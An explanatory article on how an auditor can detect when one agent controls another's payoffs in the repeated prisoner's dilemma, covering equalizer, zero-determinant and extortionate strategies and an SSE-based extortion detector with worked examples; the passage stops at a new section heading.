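# Detecting when one AI agent controls another agent's outcomes

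## What it means for one agent to control another's outcomes

When two agents interact repeatedly, one can sometimes set the other's average payoff, or tie that payoff to its own, by following a rule that works whatever the other does. Game theorists call this payoff control. The agents can be people, firms, animals or computer programs. Liu, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, note that artificial intelligence researchers have recently begun studying payoff control, usually by pairing an agent that follows a preset controlling rule with one that learns.

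Suppose an outside auditor wants to detect control from a log of the agents' moves, messages and payoffs. This is difficult because the definition of control covers everything the other agent might have done, while the log contains only what that agent did.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the theory uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) in each round. If both cooperate, each earns the reward, R = 3 points. If both defect, each earns the punishment, P = 1. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff, S = 0. Defecting earns more whichever move the other player makes (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), so two players who both defect for this reason earn 1 point each when they could have earned 3.

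In the repeated game, the same two players meet many times, and the payoff that matters is the average per round over a long run. Repetition lets a player base its next move on what has happened so far, and a strategy is the complete rule for doing so. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, define a strategy as a map from every possible finite history, including those that never occur, to a probability for each move.

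A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. Apart from the opening move, it is fully described by the probabilities (p1, p2, p3, p4) of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's last move, is (1, 0, 1, 0). Below, "the player" is the agent whose strategy is being examined, and "the co-player" is the agent whose outcomes it may control.

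### Influence and unilateral control

Each player in this game affects the other in every round. A player that switches from defection to cooperation gives the co-player 3 more points if the co-player cooperated in that round and 4 more if it defected. This is influence, meaning that one agent's behaviour changes another's outcome. Nearly every interaction worth logging involves influence, so an auditor learns little by finding it.

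Unilateral control is a stronger property. A player has it when its strategy restricts the possible payoffs, whatever strategy the co-player uses. Dimou and McAvoy define this precisely using a quantity that depends on both players' moves, such as the co-player's payoff minus 2. The player's strategy enforces the constraint if it makes the long-run expected value of that quantity zero against every opposing strategy.

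This kind of control comes in degrees. A player that always defects limits the co-player to at most 1 point per round. Some less obvious strategies set the co-player's average score at an exact value.

### An equalizer, worked through

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, described strategies they named equalizers, which give every co-player the same long-run average payoff. Their formula gives a range of these strategies. For example, (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) sets the co-player's average at 2 points.

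Suppose first that the co-player always cooperates. Then only two outcomes occur. After CC the player cooperates with probability 3/4, and after DC with probability 1/2. Let x be the share of rounds in which the player cooperates in the long run. It has to satisfy

x = (3/4)x + (1/2)(1 − x),

which gives x = 2/3. The co-player earns 3 points in those rounds and 0 in the rest, so its average is 3 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3 = 2.

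Now suppose the co-player always defects. The possible outcomes are CD and DD, and after either one the player cooperates with probability 1/4. The co-player earns 5 points in a quarter of the rounds and 1 point in the rest, for an average of 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2 points per round.

A co-player that tosses a coin each round ends at 2 as well. The player's own average, however, moves a great deal.

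| The co-player | Share of rounds in which the player cooperates | Co-player's average | Player's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always cooperates | 2/3 | 2 | 3.67 |
| tosses a coin | 3/7 | 2 | 2.36 |
| always defects | 1/4 | 2 | 0.75 |

This is possible because the player's move alone decides whether the co-player gets more or less than 2. The co-player gets 3 or 5 when the player cooperates, and 0 or 1 when the player defects. The player uses the four probabilities to correct the co-player's running average. Counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, the change from the player's last move to its new probability of cooperating is −1/4, −3/4, +1/2 or +1/4, depending on the outcome. The co-player's payoff minus 2 in those same outcomes is 1, 3, −2 or −1, so each change is minus one quarter of the excess. The player is therefore less inclined to cooperate after the co-player earns more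 than 2, and more inclined after it earns less. Because a probability can't keep rising or falling forever, the excesses and shortfalls must cancel over time.

The deviations from the enforced relation cancel quickly. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) proves that the total expected deviation stays below a constant, however many rounds the two agents play. For the equalizer above, that constant is 4 points, so over 100 rounds the co-player's expected average lies within 0.04 of the target. The bound applies to expected payoffs, which are averages over many hypothetical replays. An auditor usually has only a single run, and in a single run of 100 rounds, luck alone typically moves the co-player's average by about 0.2.

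An equalizer does not need to be a memory-one strategy. Boerlijst and colleagues also mention a cruder one, in which the player cooperates until the co-player's average payoff rises above the target, defects until it falls below, and repeats. This works for the same reason, but the player must keep a tally of everything the co-player has earned, so four probabilities cannot describe the strategy.

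### The wider family

Fifteen years after the equalizers, Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that they belong to a larger class. A zero-determinant strategy forces a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs; the name comes from a determinant in the derivation that the player can set to zero by its own choice of probabilities. Four kinds matter most, and Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, set out the definitions side by side:

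- An equalizer fixes the co-player's average payoff at one value, which in this game can lie anywhere from 1 to 3.
- An extortionate strategy keeps the player's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 at a fixed multiple, above one, of the co-player's surplus. With a multiple of 2, a co-player that averages 1.5 faces a player that averages 2.
- A generous strategy measures from the other end: the player falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 by a fixed multiple, above one, of the co-player's shortfall, so the co-player never does worse than the player.
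- A fair strategy makes the two averages equal, and tit-for-tat is the standard example.

Tit-for-tat fully meets the definition, even though it seems benign, because the two players' average payoffs converge whatever the co-player does. This holds only in an infinitely repeated game. Dimou and McAvoy prove that when a game has some chance of stopping after each round, no strategy in this prisoner's dilemma can enforce exactly equal expected payoffs. The gap is small in practice, since by Ueda's bound the two expected totals never differ by more than 5 points, the difference made by one unanswered defection.

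McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) write in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* that the discovery surprised the game theory community. The prisoner's dilemma was already perhaps the most thoroughly studied game, and researchers had generally assumed that no simple strategy could enforce a claim to an unfair share. They knew that tit-for-tat ties the two players' scores together, but Press and Dyson remark that someone who knew only that case might have supposed that all such ties had to be symmetrical. Press and Dyson showed that a co-player that remembers the last thousand rounds does no better against a memory-one player than some co-player that remembers only one. They also showed that a co-player cannot escape the relation between the scores by changing its rule from move to move. They wrote that they knew of no earlier recognition of these strategies, although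 Boerlijst and colleagues had published the equalizers in 1997, with a proof that covers every co-player.

### Winning and harm

The last column of the table shows why scores are a poor guide to control. Against a co-player that always defects, the equalizer player averages 0.75 and the co-player averages 2, even though the equalizer player fully controls the co-player's payoff. The co-player determines the equalizer player's own payoff. Press and Dyson proved that no player in this game can set its own score, except with a degenerate strategy that repeats its first move forever. Control doesn't ensure evolutionary success either. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones.

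A lopsided score can also arise without such control. The strategy win-stay, lose-shift, written (1, 0, 0, 1), repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 and changes it after earning 0 or 1. If a player using it opens with a defection against someone who always cooperates, it keeps defecting and earns 5 points a round to the co-player's 0. An auditor might well suspect exploitation, but the same player loses to a co-player that always defects, averaging 0.5 points a round to the co-player's 3. The 5–0 result depends on the co-player's unconditional cooperation, and the player's strategy does not enforce it.

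Control need not hurt the co-player. The equalizer (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3) guarantees its co-player 3 points a round, the full reward for mutual cooperation, even if the co-player never cooperates. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that generous strategies forgive defecting opponents and still dominate in evolving populations. A co-player that averages only 1 point against tit-for-tat does so because it defects. Whether control is exploitative, neutral or fair depends on which relation the player enforces, so an auditor has to establish that the player enforces a relation before judging whether the control is fair.

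### The payoff region

On a graph with the co-player's average payoff on the horizontal axis and the player's on the vertical, the possible results fill a four-sided figure with corners at (3, 3), (0, 5), (1, 1) and (5, 0) if both are free to choose any strategy. Once the player settles on a strategy, only part of the figure remains possible. This part, called the payoff region, contains every pair of averages that some co-player could produce against that strategy.

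Under most strategies, the possible payoff pairs fill an area. Suppose an agent plays win-stay, lose-shift and opens with cooperation. A co-player that always cooperates ends at (3, 3), one that always defects ends at (3, 0.5), and one that alternates between the two moves, starting with cooperation, ends at (2.25, 2.25). These three points don't lie on a straight line, and a co-player can also reach the mixtures between them, so the possible pairs fill an area. For memory-one strategies in the endless game, Mirani and McAvoy describe this area as the smallest convex shape around at most eleven points.

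A zero-determinant strategy shrinks the region to a line. The equalizer with target 2 gives a vertical line from (2, 0.75) to (2, 3.67), which runs across the whole figure. Tit-for-tat gives the diagonal from (1, 1) to (3, 3). An extortionate line starts at (1, 1) and rises above that diagonal, while a generous line ends at (3, 3) and otherwise lies below it. Along a rising line, the co-player can improve its own result only by improving the player's result too, and on the equalizer's vertical line it can't improve its own result at all.

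A line is an extreme case, and some weaker restrictions also count as control. Mirani and McAvoy mention strategies that only cap the co-player's payoff. Liu and colleagues study a game in which each player privately leans towards cooperation or defection and incurs a penalty for acting against that leaning. They prove that no strategy there can force an exact line. Under certain conditions on the penalties, though, a player can still keep the co-player's average payoff below a chosen value or keep its own average above the co-player's, and an auditor who searched only for lines would miss both.

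### From one log to every possible co-player

The payoff region includes the payoffs from every strategy the co-player could have used, but a log of one long interaction gives an auditor only one point in it. Many different lines and areas contain that point, so the auditor cannot identify the region from that point alone.

The full sequence of moves helps in detecting control, but it may not be enough. Compare the equalizer (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) with the strategy (3/4, 3/4, 1/2, 1/2). Against a co-player that always cooperates, the two behave identically, and the co-player averages 2 in both cases. If the co-player switched to always defecting, it would still average 2 against the equalizer but would average 3.67 against the other strategy. Only the equalizer controls its co-player's payoff, but nobody could tell the two apart from a log in which the co-player always cooperates, however long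 the log is.

An auditor does not have to watch every possible co-player, because knowing the player's strategy is enough. If the player sticks to a memory-one strategy, four probabilities determine the payoff region against all co-players, including those with long memories and those that keep changing. Detecting control then means estimating the player's strategy, and how well an auditor can do this depends on the material available.

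An auditor who has only a record of the moves can estimate a player's strategy by counting how often the player cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes, though only for outcomes that occurred. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) observes that repeated play gives each participant enough data to estimate the other's strategy in this way. To determine whether the player controls the other's outcomes, the auditor also needs to know the game's payoffs, because four probabilities that make a strategy an equalizer under one set of payoffs may enforce nothing under another. If the payoffs are known, the auditor can measure how close the estimates come to satisfying the equations for a given kind of control. The test for extortion in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* is based on this idea.

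If a log records both moves and payoffs, the auditor can check more directly. When the player has met several co-players, the auditor can plot each pair of average payoffs and see whether the points fall on a line. Knowing the payoffs also lets the auditor drop some suspicions early, because Dimou and McAvoy show that linear programming, a fast and standard method, can decide whether any strategy could enforce a given relation in a given game. However, the recorded payoffs may be incomplete. In the game that Liu and colleagues study, part of each agent's payoff depends on its private leaning, which the other agent cannot see and a log of moves would not contain.

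Messages can also show how a player says it would respond to a situation that may never arise, which moves alone cannot show. For example, a player may write "if you undercut me, I will do the same for ten rounds." Press and Dyson compare extorting a co-player that can reason about the player's intentions to an ultimatum, in which the co-player may accept or refuse an unfair division. In a log with messages, that offer may be written out. The player may be bluffing, though, so if the threat was never tested, the auditor knows what the player announced but not its strategy.

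An auditor is best placed when they have the agent itself and can run it again. They can then choose the co-player, make it defect where the original one always cooperated, and observe the responses missing from the log. *Active Player Modeling in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* models a player by interacting with it in this way. The number of trials is still finite, and the agent being tested has to be in the same condition as the agent in the log. It may respond differently now if it has kept learning since then, or if it started the original interaction with a memory the auditor cannot restore.

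## An extortionate player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

An auditor's job is easiest with a complete, error-free log of a repeated, or "iterated", prisoner's dilemma in which the player sticks to one memory-one strategy. The auditor knows the payoffs, can count how the player responds to each outcome, and only has to work out whether those responses amount to control.

A useful strategy to look for is Extort-2, from *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2012). It cooperates with probabilities (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) after CC, CD, DC and DD. Over a long run, its surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 point is always twice the co-player's. Its moves might still look fairly friendly to someone skimming them, because it usually continues mutual cooperation and cooperates after half of the co-player's one-sided defections.

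### Why the payoffs must fall on a line

The proof only requires counting the player's own moves. In a match of N + 1 rounds, rounds 1 to N and rounds 2 to N + 1 share every round except the first and the last. The player's number of cooperative moves therefore differs by at most 1 between the two ranges, and its cooperation rate differs by at most 1/N, which approaches zero as the match gets longer.

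Now write vCC, vCD, vDC and vDD for the shares of rounds that end in each outcome, with the player's move first. The player cooperated in the CC and CD rounds, so its cooperation rate is vCC + vCD. Its strategy also determines its rate one round later, which is p1 vCC + p2 vCD + p3 vDC + p4 vDD. In the long run these two rates are equal, and moving everything to one side gives

(p1 − 1)vCC + (p2 − 1)vCD + p3 vDC + p4 vDD = 0.

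The co-player's strategy does not appear in this equation. The co-player can change the shares, but the weighted sum is always zero.

The average payoffs are weighted sums of the same four shares. The player earns Sx = (3, 0, 5, 1) in the four outcomes and the co-player earns Sy = (3, 5, 0, 1). Suppose the player picks its probabilities so that, for some constants α, β and γ,

(p1 − 1, p2 − 1, p3, p4) = αSx + βSy + γ,

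where γ is added to every entry. Multiply each entry by the share of its outcome and add up. The left side comes to zero, as just shown. On the right, Sx turns into the player's average payoff sX, Sy turns into the co-player's average sY, and γ stays as it is because the shares add up to 1. The result is

αsX + βsY + γ = 0,

a straight-line relation that holds against every co-player. Press and Dyson derived the same relation with determinants.

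For Extort-2, the entries on the left are (−1/9, −1/2, 1/3, 0), so the constants have to satisfy four equations:

3α + 3β + γ = −1/9  
5β + γ = −1/2  
5α + γ = 1/3  
α + β + γ = 0

Subtracting the last equation from the top one gives α + β = −1/18, and therefore γ = 1/18. The two middle equations then give β = −1/9 and α = 1/18. Multiplying the payoff relation by 18 turns it into sX − 2sY + 1 = 0, or

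sX − 1 = 2(sY − 1).

The extortion factor χ equals −β/α, which is 2 here. A co-player that always cooperates averages 2.25 points against Extort-2, while the player averages 3.5. If the co-player alternates between cooperating and defecting, it averages 1.77 and the player averages 2.54. If it always defects, both average 1. The co-player does best by always cooperating, which also gives the player its highest score.

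The relation holds only approximately in a short game. The two counts of cooperative moves can differ by 1, and α is 1/18, so the player's expected total surplus can differ from twice the co-player's by up to 18 points. That is less than 0.01 points per round over 2,000 rounds but 0.9 points per round over 20, so an auditor with a short log may not see the factor of 2 clearly in the two scores.

### One equation for the whole family

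Because three constants generate four entries, the four probabilities of a zero-determinant strategy can't all vary freely. Eliminating the constants leaves a single equation that an auditor can check directly. From the general form of the four equations above,

(p1 − 1) − p4 = 2(α + β)  
3p4 − (p1 − 1) = 2γ  
(p2 − 1) + p3 = 5(α + β) + 2γ.

Substituting the top two lines into the bottom one and collecting terms gives

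−3p1 + 2p2 + 2p3 − p4 + 1 = 0.

*The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (Chen, Wang and Fu, 2022) gives a version for arbitrary payoffs, which reduces to this one when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Extort-2 passes, since −8/3 + 1 + 2/3 − 0 + 1 = 0. Tit-for-tat also passes, since −3 + 0 + 2 − 0 + 1 = 0. A player that tosses a coin every round gets −1.5 + 1 + 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1 and fails. Every player that cooperates with the same probability after all four outcomes also gets 1, including those that always cooperate or always defect.

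If a player passes, p1 and p4 also show where its line crosses the diagonal of equal payoffs. The crossing is at

(3p4 + 1 − p1) / (p4 + 1 − p1)

points. This comes to 1 for Extort-2 and 2 for the equalizer (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4). For tit-for-tat the formula gives 0/0, because its line is the diagonal itself.

The equation has two exceptions. The strategy (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats its own opening move forever, passes only because α, β and γ are all zero, so passing gives it no control. A coin-flipper fails even though its possible payoff pairs lie on a line. They do so because it ignores the co-player, which leaves only the co-player's cooperation rate to vary. A co-player that always cooperates averages 1.5 against the coin-flipper's 4, and one that always defects averages 3 against the coin-flipper's 0.5. An auditor who plotted these pairs would see a falling line and might suspect a deliberate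 rule, but the coin-flipper fails the equation because its line doesn't come from responding to the co-player.

For extortion, the line must cross the diagonal at the mutual-defection payoff of 1. This requires p4 = 0, so an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection. The equation then becomes p1 = (2p2 + 2p3 + 1)/3. The remaining condition, χ > 1, is equivalent to p2 + p3 < 1, so the player's two probabilities of cooperating after rounds in which the moves differed average less than one half.

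### Measuring the distance from extortion

Probabilities estimated from a real log will almost never satisfy these conditions exactly, even if the player is a perfect extortioner. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper, Glynatsi and Gillard, preprint 2019, published in *PLOS ONE* 2024) therefore measures how far the estimates are from the nearest solution.

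The method begins with the counts. For each outcome, the auditor divides the number of times the player cooperated next by the number of times the outcome occurred with another round after it. If an outcome never occurred, the paper substitutes the player's overall cooperation rate. The auditor then subtracts 1 from the estimates of p1 and p2, as in the derivation, and looks for the α and β that bring the extortion equations

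(2α + 2β, −α + 4β, 4α − β, 0)

as close as possible to the four measured entries. "Close" has its usual least-squares meaning: the method squares the four differences and makes their sum as small as it can. That smallest sum is the SSE, or sum of squared errors, and the best-fitting constants give χ = −β/α. An auditor suspects extortion if the SSE is below some threshold and χ is above 1.

Under the payoffs used here, the calculation simplifies to

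SSE = (−3p1 + 2p2 + 2p3 + 1)² / 17 + p4².

The squared bracket measures how badly the first three probabilities violate the condition on p1, and p4² penalises any cooperation after mutual defection. The formula reproduces values in the paper, including 1.235 for a player measured at (1, 1, 1, 1).

The published version is the better source for programming the method. The 2019 preprint reverses the signs of the first two entries where it defines them, as well as the inequality that separates extortion from generosity. The published version corrects both errors, but one of its two expanded formulas for the SSE is missing a minus sign. Computing the squared distance directly avoids that problem.

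### A log of twenty rounds

The paper includes a short log in which Extort-2 plays against a co-player that alternates between the two moves:

The player cooperated in rounds 1, 2, 6, 12, 13, 14 and 18, and defected in the other 13 rounds. The co-player cooperated in every odd-numbered round and defected in every even-numbered one.

The final round has no successor, which leaves 19 responses to count.

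| Outcome | Responses in the log | Times the player cooperated | Measured probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.889 |
| CD | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| DC | 8 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| DD | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taken literally, the measured values do not meet the condition for extortion. With p2 = 0.2 and p3 = 0.375, p1 would have to be about 0.72, but it is 1 in the log.

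To find the nearest extortionate strategy, start from the measured entries (0, −0.8, 0.375, 0). Multiplying them by the coefficients of α in the extortion equations and adding gives 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3. Doing the same with the coefficients of β gives −3.2 − 0.375 = −3.575. The least-squares solution is then

α = (21 × 2.3 − 4 × 3.575) / 425 = 0.08  
β = (4 × 2.3 − 21 × 3.575) / 425 = −0.155.

This makes χ = 0.155/0.08, or about 1.94, very near the true value of 2. The fitted strategy is (0.85, 0.3, 0.475, 0), which differs from the measured one by 0.15, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Squaring and adding these differences gives an SSE of 0.0425.

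The method finds χ even though some of the estimated probabilities are far off. In the log, p2 appears to be 0.2 when it is really 0.5. As a result, the fitted α and β are both about 40 percent too large, but χ depends only on their ratio, so most of the error cancels. Chen and colleagues describe this geometrically. If (p1, p2, p3) are coordinates in a cube, all strategies with the same factor and the same crossing point lie on one straight line through the corner (1, 1, 0), and an error along that line leaves χ unchanged. Axelrod, an open-source Python library of strategies for this game, contains two such strategies, Extort-2 and a second version, (7/8, 7/16, 3/8, 0), which cooperates at different rates but also enforces a factor of 2.

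This result was also partly luck. If the player had cooperated after two of the five CD rounds instead of one, with the other counts unchanged, the estimate would have been 1.51. If it had never cooperated after CD, the estimate would have been 2.34. A log this short therefore supports a suspicion of extortion at a factor somewhere around 2, but it is too short to give the factor to two decimal places.

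The scores provide a rough check. Over the 20 rounds, the player averaged 2.55 points and the co-player 1.8. Their surpluses over 1 were therefore 1.55 and 0.8, again a ratio of 1.94. This agreement is closer than an auditor should expect from 20 rounds.

### What the two numbers pick out

The table below shows which players the method would flag by applying it to strategies whose exact probabilities are known, so there is no sampling error and there are no missing outcomes. The third column is the left side of the one-equation test, which is zero for a zero-determinant strategy.

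| Strategy | Probabilities | One-equation test | SSE | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extort-2 | (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Joss | (0.9, 0, 0.9, 0) | 0.1 | 0.0006 | 1.24 |
| Equalizer with target 2 | (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | 0 | 0.066 | 2.4 |
| A generous strategy, ZD-GTFT-2 | (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) | 0 | 0.066 | 0.89 |
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.059 | −2.89 |
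| Coin-flipper | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 0.38 | 3.86 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | −3 | 1.24 | 16 |
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1.24 | 0.06 |

Identifying extortion requires both the SSE and χ. A player that always defects has an SSE of only 0.059, lower than the equalizer's, because it meets the condition p4 = 0 and its other probabilities are not very far from the extortion plane. An auditor who looked only at the SSE would therefore mistake this player for an extortionist, but its χ is −2.89, and extortion requires a value above 1. The coin-flipper's χ of 3.86 would suggest severe extortion if its SSE were not so high.

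Joss is a borderline case that the method handles sensibly. It plays tit-for-tat but replaces a tenth of its cooperative moves with defections. It is not quite a zero-determinant strategy, so a test that required exact equality would reject it, but it is close enough that its possible payoffs almost form a line, which slightly favours Joss.

The equalizer is harder to classify. Its SSE is low and its χ is well above 1, so an auditor using a fairly loose threshold would label it an extortioner with a factor of 2.4. The equalizer does control its co-player, but the factor is meaningless because the co-player averages 2 points whatever the equalizer's own surplus is. The one-equation test avoids this mistake because the equalizer passes it with a crossing point of 2, while extortion requires a crossing point of 1. An auditor who cares about control in general should run this test as well as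 computing the SSE, which measures only distance from extortion.

### Tests on simulated players

Knight and colleagues first tried their detector on the 19 strategies in Stewart and Plotkin's tournament. They ran each 2,000-round match 60 times to measure the response rates accurately. Extort-2's average SSE was close to zero, while the average for a player that always cooperates was much higher. Extort-2 also beat its co-players in many matches. The generous strategy ZD-GTFT-2 had a factor below 1, so the method did not classify it as an extortioner.

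The paper then compares measured and theoretical factors for 16 strategies in a larger tournament. For extortioners with true factors of 2, 3, 4 and 10, the measured values were 1.998, 3.002, 4.000 and 10.007, so the counting and fitting work when a log is long. But the paper presents all 16 as zero-determinant strategies, and some of them are not. For example, it gives win-stay, lose-shift a "theoretical" factor of 16, which is just what the fit returns for that strategy's exact probabilities. The paper suggests that SSE values above 1 occur because some strategies designed to extort don't manage it in every match. A simpler explanation for win-stay, lose-shift is that the strategy itself is not close to extortionate, since its exact probabilities already give an SSE of 1.24.

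The larger tournament had 204 strategies, many with memories far longer than one round. It is a better test for an auditor, who will rarely know in advance how much an agent remembers. The detector still reduces each player to four response rates per match, whatever rule the player follows.

| Strategy | Rank by score | Points per round | Share of matches won | Share of rounds in mutual defection | Mean SSE |
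|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% | 1.06 |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% | 0.77 |
| Extort-2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% | 0.02 |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% | 0.06 |

The extortioners stood out by SSE but scored poorly. Extort-2 beat its co-player in 85 percent of matches but finished 200th because it spent about two-thirds of its rounds in mutual defection. Its wins and points are much like those of a player that always defects, so an auditor with only the final scores could hardly tell the two apart. The auditor could distinguish them by their median factors, which are 2.0 for Extort-2 and −2.9 for the player that always defects.

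### Players that extort only some opponents

The top scorers, by contrast, cooperated with one another and had high SSE values in those matches, but their values were lower against many weak opponents. Knight and colleagues read this as selective extortion, in which a player exploits co-players that put up with it and cooperates with those that don't. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, had similarly found that zero-determinant strategies could be evolutionarily stable if extra information let them recognise each other.

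The selective players learned to extort without being designed to. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies to perform well against more than 170 opponents. They used evolutionary and particle-swarm algorithms, which repeatedly adjust a strategy and keep the changes that help. Several of the resulting strategies took top places in the 204-strategy tournament. Exploiting weak opponents evidently helped them score, so an auditor can't dismiss extortion just because nobody programmed it.

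The evidence for selective extortion is good but incomplete. Against the weakest opponents, the top scorers also spent many rounds in mutual defection, and mostly defecting is enough to give a player a low SSE. Some of the low values may therefore come from ordinary defection rather than extortion. Telling the two apart would require χ for each of those matches, but the summary figures give only each strategy's median χ over all opponents. For the top scorers that median is 0.06, the value for unconditional cooperation, so it reflects their cooperative matches and gives no information about the others.

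An auditor looking for selective extortion should examine each co-player separately and check how SSE varies across matches. Extort-2 has a low SSE in nearly every match and a high one in a few. A selective player has a high SSE in most matches, and the auditor should investigate the few co-players against whom it is low.

Pooling the matches can hide this pattern. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) used the SSE as one of many measures of 195 strategies in 45,600 simulated tournaments. It found that the winners were somewhat extortionate, but not consistently so. In its standard tournaments, a lower SSE went with a better rank (correlation 0.47). That seems to contradict the 204-strategy tournament, in which the best scorers had high SSE values and the extortioners ranked near the bottom.

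The likely explanation is that the two papers average at different stages. Glynatsi and colleagues did not record the individual matches, so they presumably calculated SSE from response rates that combine all of a strategy's opponents. Those rates describe the strategy's average play, which no single opponent faced. For instance, the trained strategy PSO Gambler 1_1_1 had a mean SSE of 0.74 over separate matches in the 204-strategy tournament. In an example tournament that Glynatsi and colleagues print, its combined response rates were (1, 0.283, 0, 0.136), which give an SSE of only 0.14. This comparison is rough because the opponents were not the same.

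An auditor is also more likely to meet selective players where successful strategies spread. Knight and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-scoring strategies became more common, and only 39 strategies ended with more than 1 percent of the population. These survivors tended to have high SSE values in most matches and low values in a few. This fits the conclusion of *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) that zero-determinant strategies can act as catalysts in large, well-mixed populations but are not the long-term outcome.

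### When an outcome never occurs

Tit-for-tat satisfies the extortion equations exactly, with a factor of 1, so its SSE should be zero. Its mean SSE in the 204-strategy tournament was 0.77 in both the preprint and the published version. The discrepancy comes from how the method fills in missing responses, not from tit-for-tat departing from its rule.

Suppose tit-for-tat meets a co-player that never defects. Both cooperate throughout, so the log contains only CC. The auditor measures p1 = 1 and has no data on p2, p3 or p4. The method fills in each missing value with tit-for-tat's overall cooperation rate in the match, which is 1. The resulting estimate is (1, 1, 1, 1), or unconditional cooperation, with an SSE of 1.24, although the true p2 and p4 are both 0. Tit-for-tat's median χ in the tournament was 0.06, the value for (1, 1, 1, 1), which suggests that this happened in a large share of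 its matches. Against a co-player that always defects, the same procedure pushes the estimates towards (0, 0, 0, 0), and tit-for-tat looks like an unconditional defector.

Real extortion can go undetected in the same way. When Extort-2 plays a co-player that always cooperates, the log contains only CC and DC, so the auditor can measure p1 and p3 but not p2 and p4. (The paper lists p3 and p4 as the missing pair, which appears to be a slip, since DC does occur in this match.) Extort-2 cooperates in three-quarters of these rounds, so the method enters 3/4 for both missing values, whose true values are 1/2 and 0. This raises the SSE from 0 to about 0.58 and lowers χ to 1.22, although the player averages 3.5 points to the co-player's 2.25. The detector can therefore fail when the victim complies completely, which is also when the extortioner gains most.

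According to the paper, a high SSE implies that a strategy is not extortionate. An auditor can reasonably draw that conclusion if all four outcomes have occurred many times, but not if most of the SSE comes from a value invented for a missing response. In the example above, the invented value of p4 accounts for 0.56 of the 0.58 SSE.

A safer procedure is to try every value from 0 to 1 for a missing response and report the range of results. For Extort-2 against the cooperator, the SSE then runs from 0 to 1.06, so the log is inconclusive. No filler value can change that, because the log has no record of the missing responses. Knight and colleagues also suggest measuring strategies in an environment noisy enough to produce the rare outcomes, although errors in moves or records also distort the estimates.

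### Choosing a threshold

A suitable cut-off for the SSE depends on the number of observations in the log, and the paper does not propose one. In the 20-round log, the counts were so small that chance alone would give a genuine Extort-2 player an average SSE of about 0.04, so a cut-off of 0.01 would miss it more than half the time. With a hundred times as many observations of each outcome, the average would fall to about 0.0004, and a cut-off of 0.01 would be looser than necessary.

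The co-player also matters because it influences which outcomes occur. Knight and colleagues tracked the SSE during matches and found that about 10 rounds were enough to recognise that EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 was not playing a zero-determinant strategy against either of two opponents. The equalizer with target 2 was recognisable after about 10 rounds against one opponent but took longer against the other. They caution that some cases may need many interactions.

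An auditor can set the threshold by simulation. The Axelrod library can run known extortioners and a wide range of other strategies against the logged co-player, or a close imitation of it, for the same number of rounds as in the log. The auditor then computes the SSE and χ for each simulated match and picks a threshold that catches most of the extortioners without flagging too many of the other strategies. The simulated non-extortioners should include plain defectors, equalizers and players like Joss, since these are the most likely to be mistaken for extortioners. If some outcomes are missing from the real log, the comparison should use only simulated matches that lack the same outcomes.

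The choice of threshold should also depend on how common extortion is. If 10 of 1,000 players extort, a threshold that catches 9 of them but also flags 5 percent of the others would flag about 50 innocent players. Fewer than one in six flagged players would then be an extortioner. That may be acceptable for deciding whom to examine more closely, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty.

Knight and colleagues therefore speak of "suspicion" of extortion. Even with a perfect threshold and plenty of data, their method shows only how the player responded on average to this co-player. A memory-one player has the same four response rates against every co-player, but if the player has a longer memory, the measured averages may apply only to this match. The selective players in the tournament had response rates near the extortion plane with some co-players and far from it with others, so a victim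 who changed its behaviour might have received different responses.

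## The same player when moves or records contain errors

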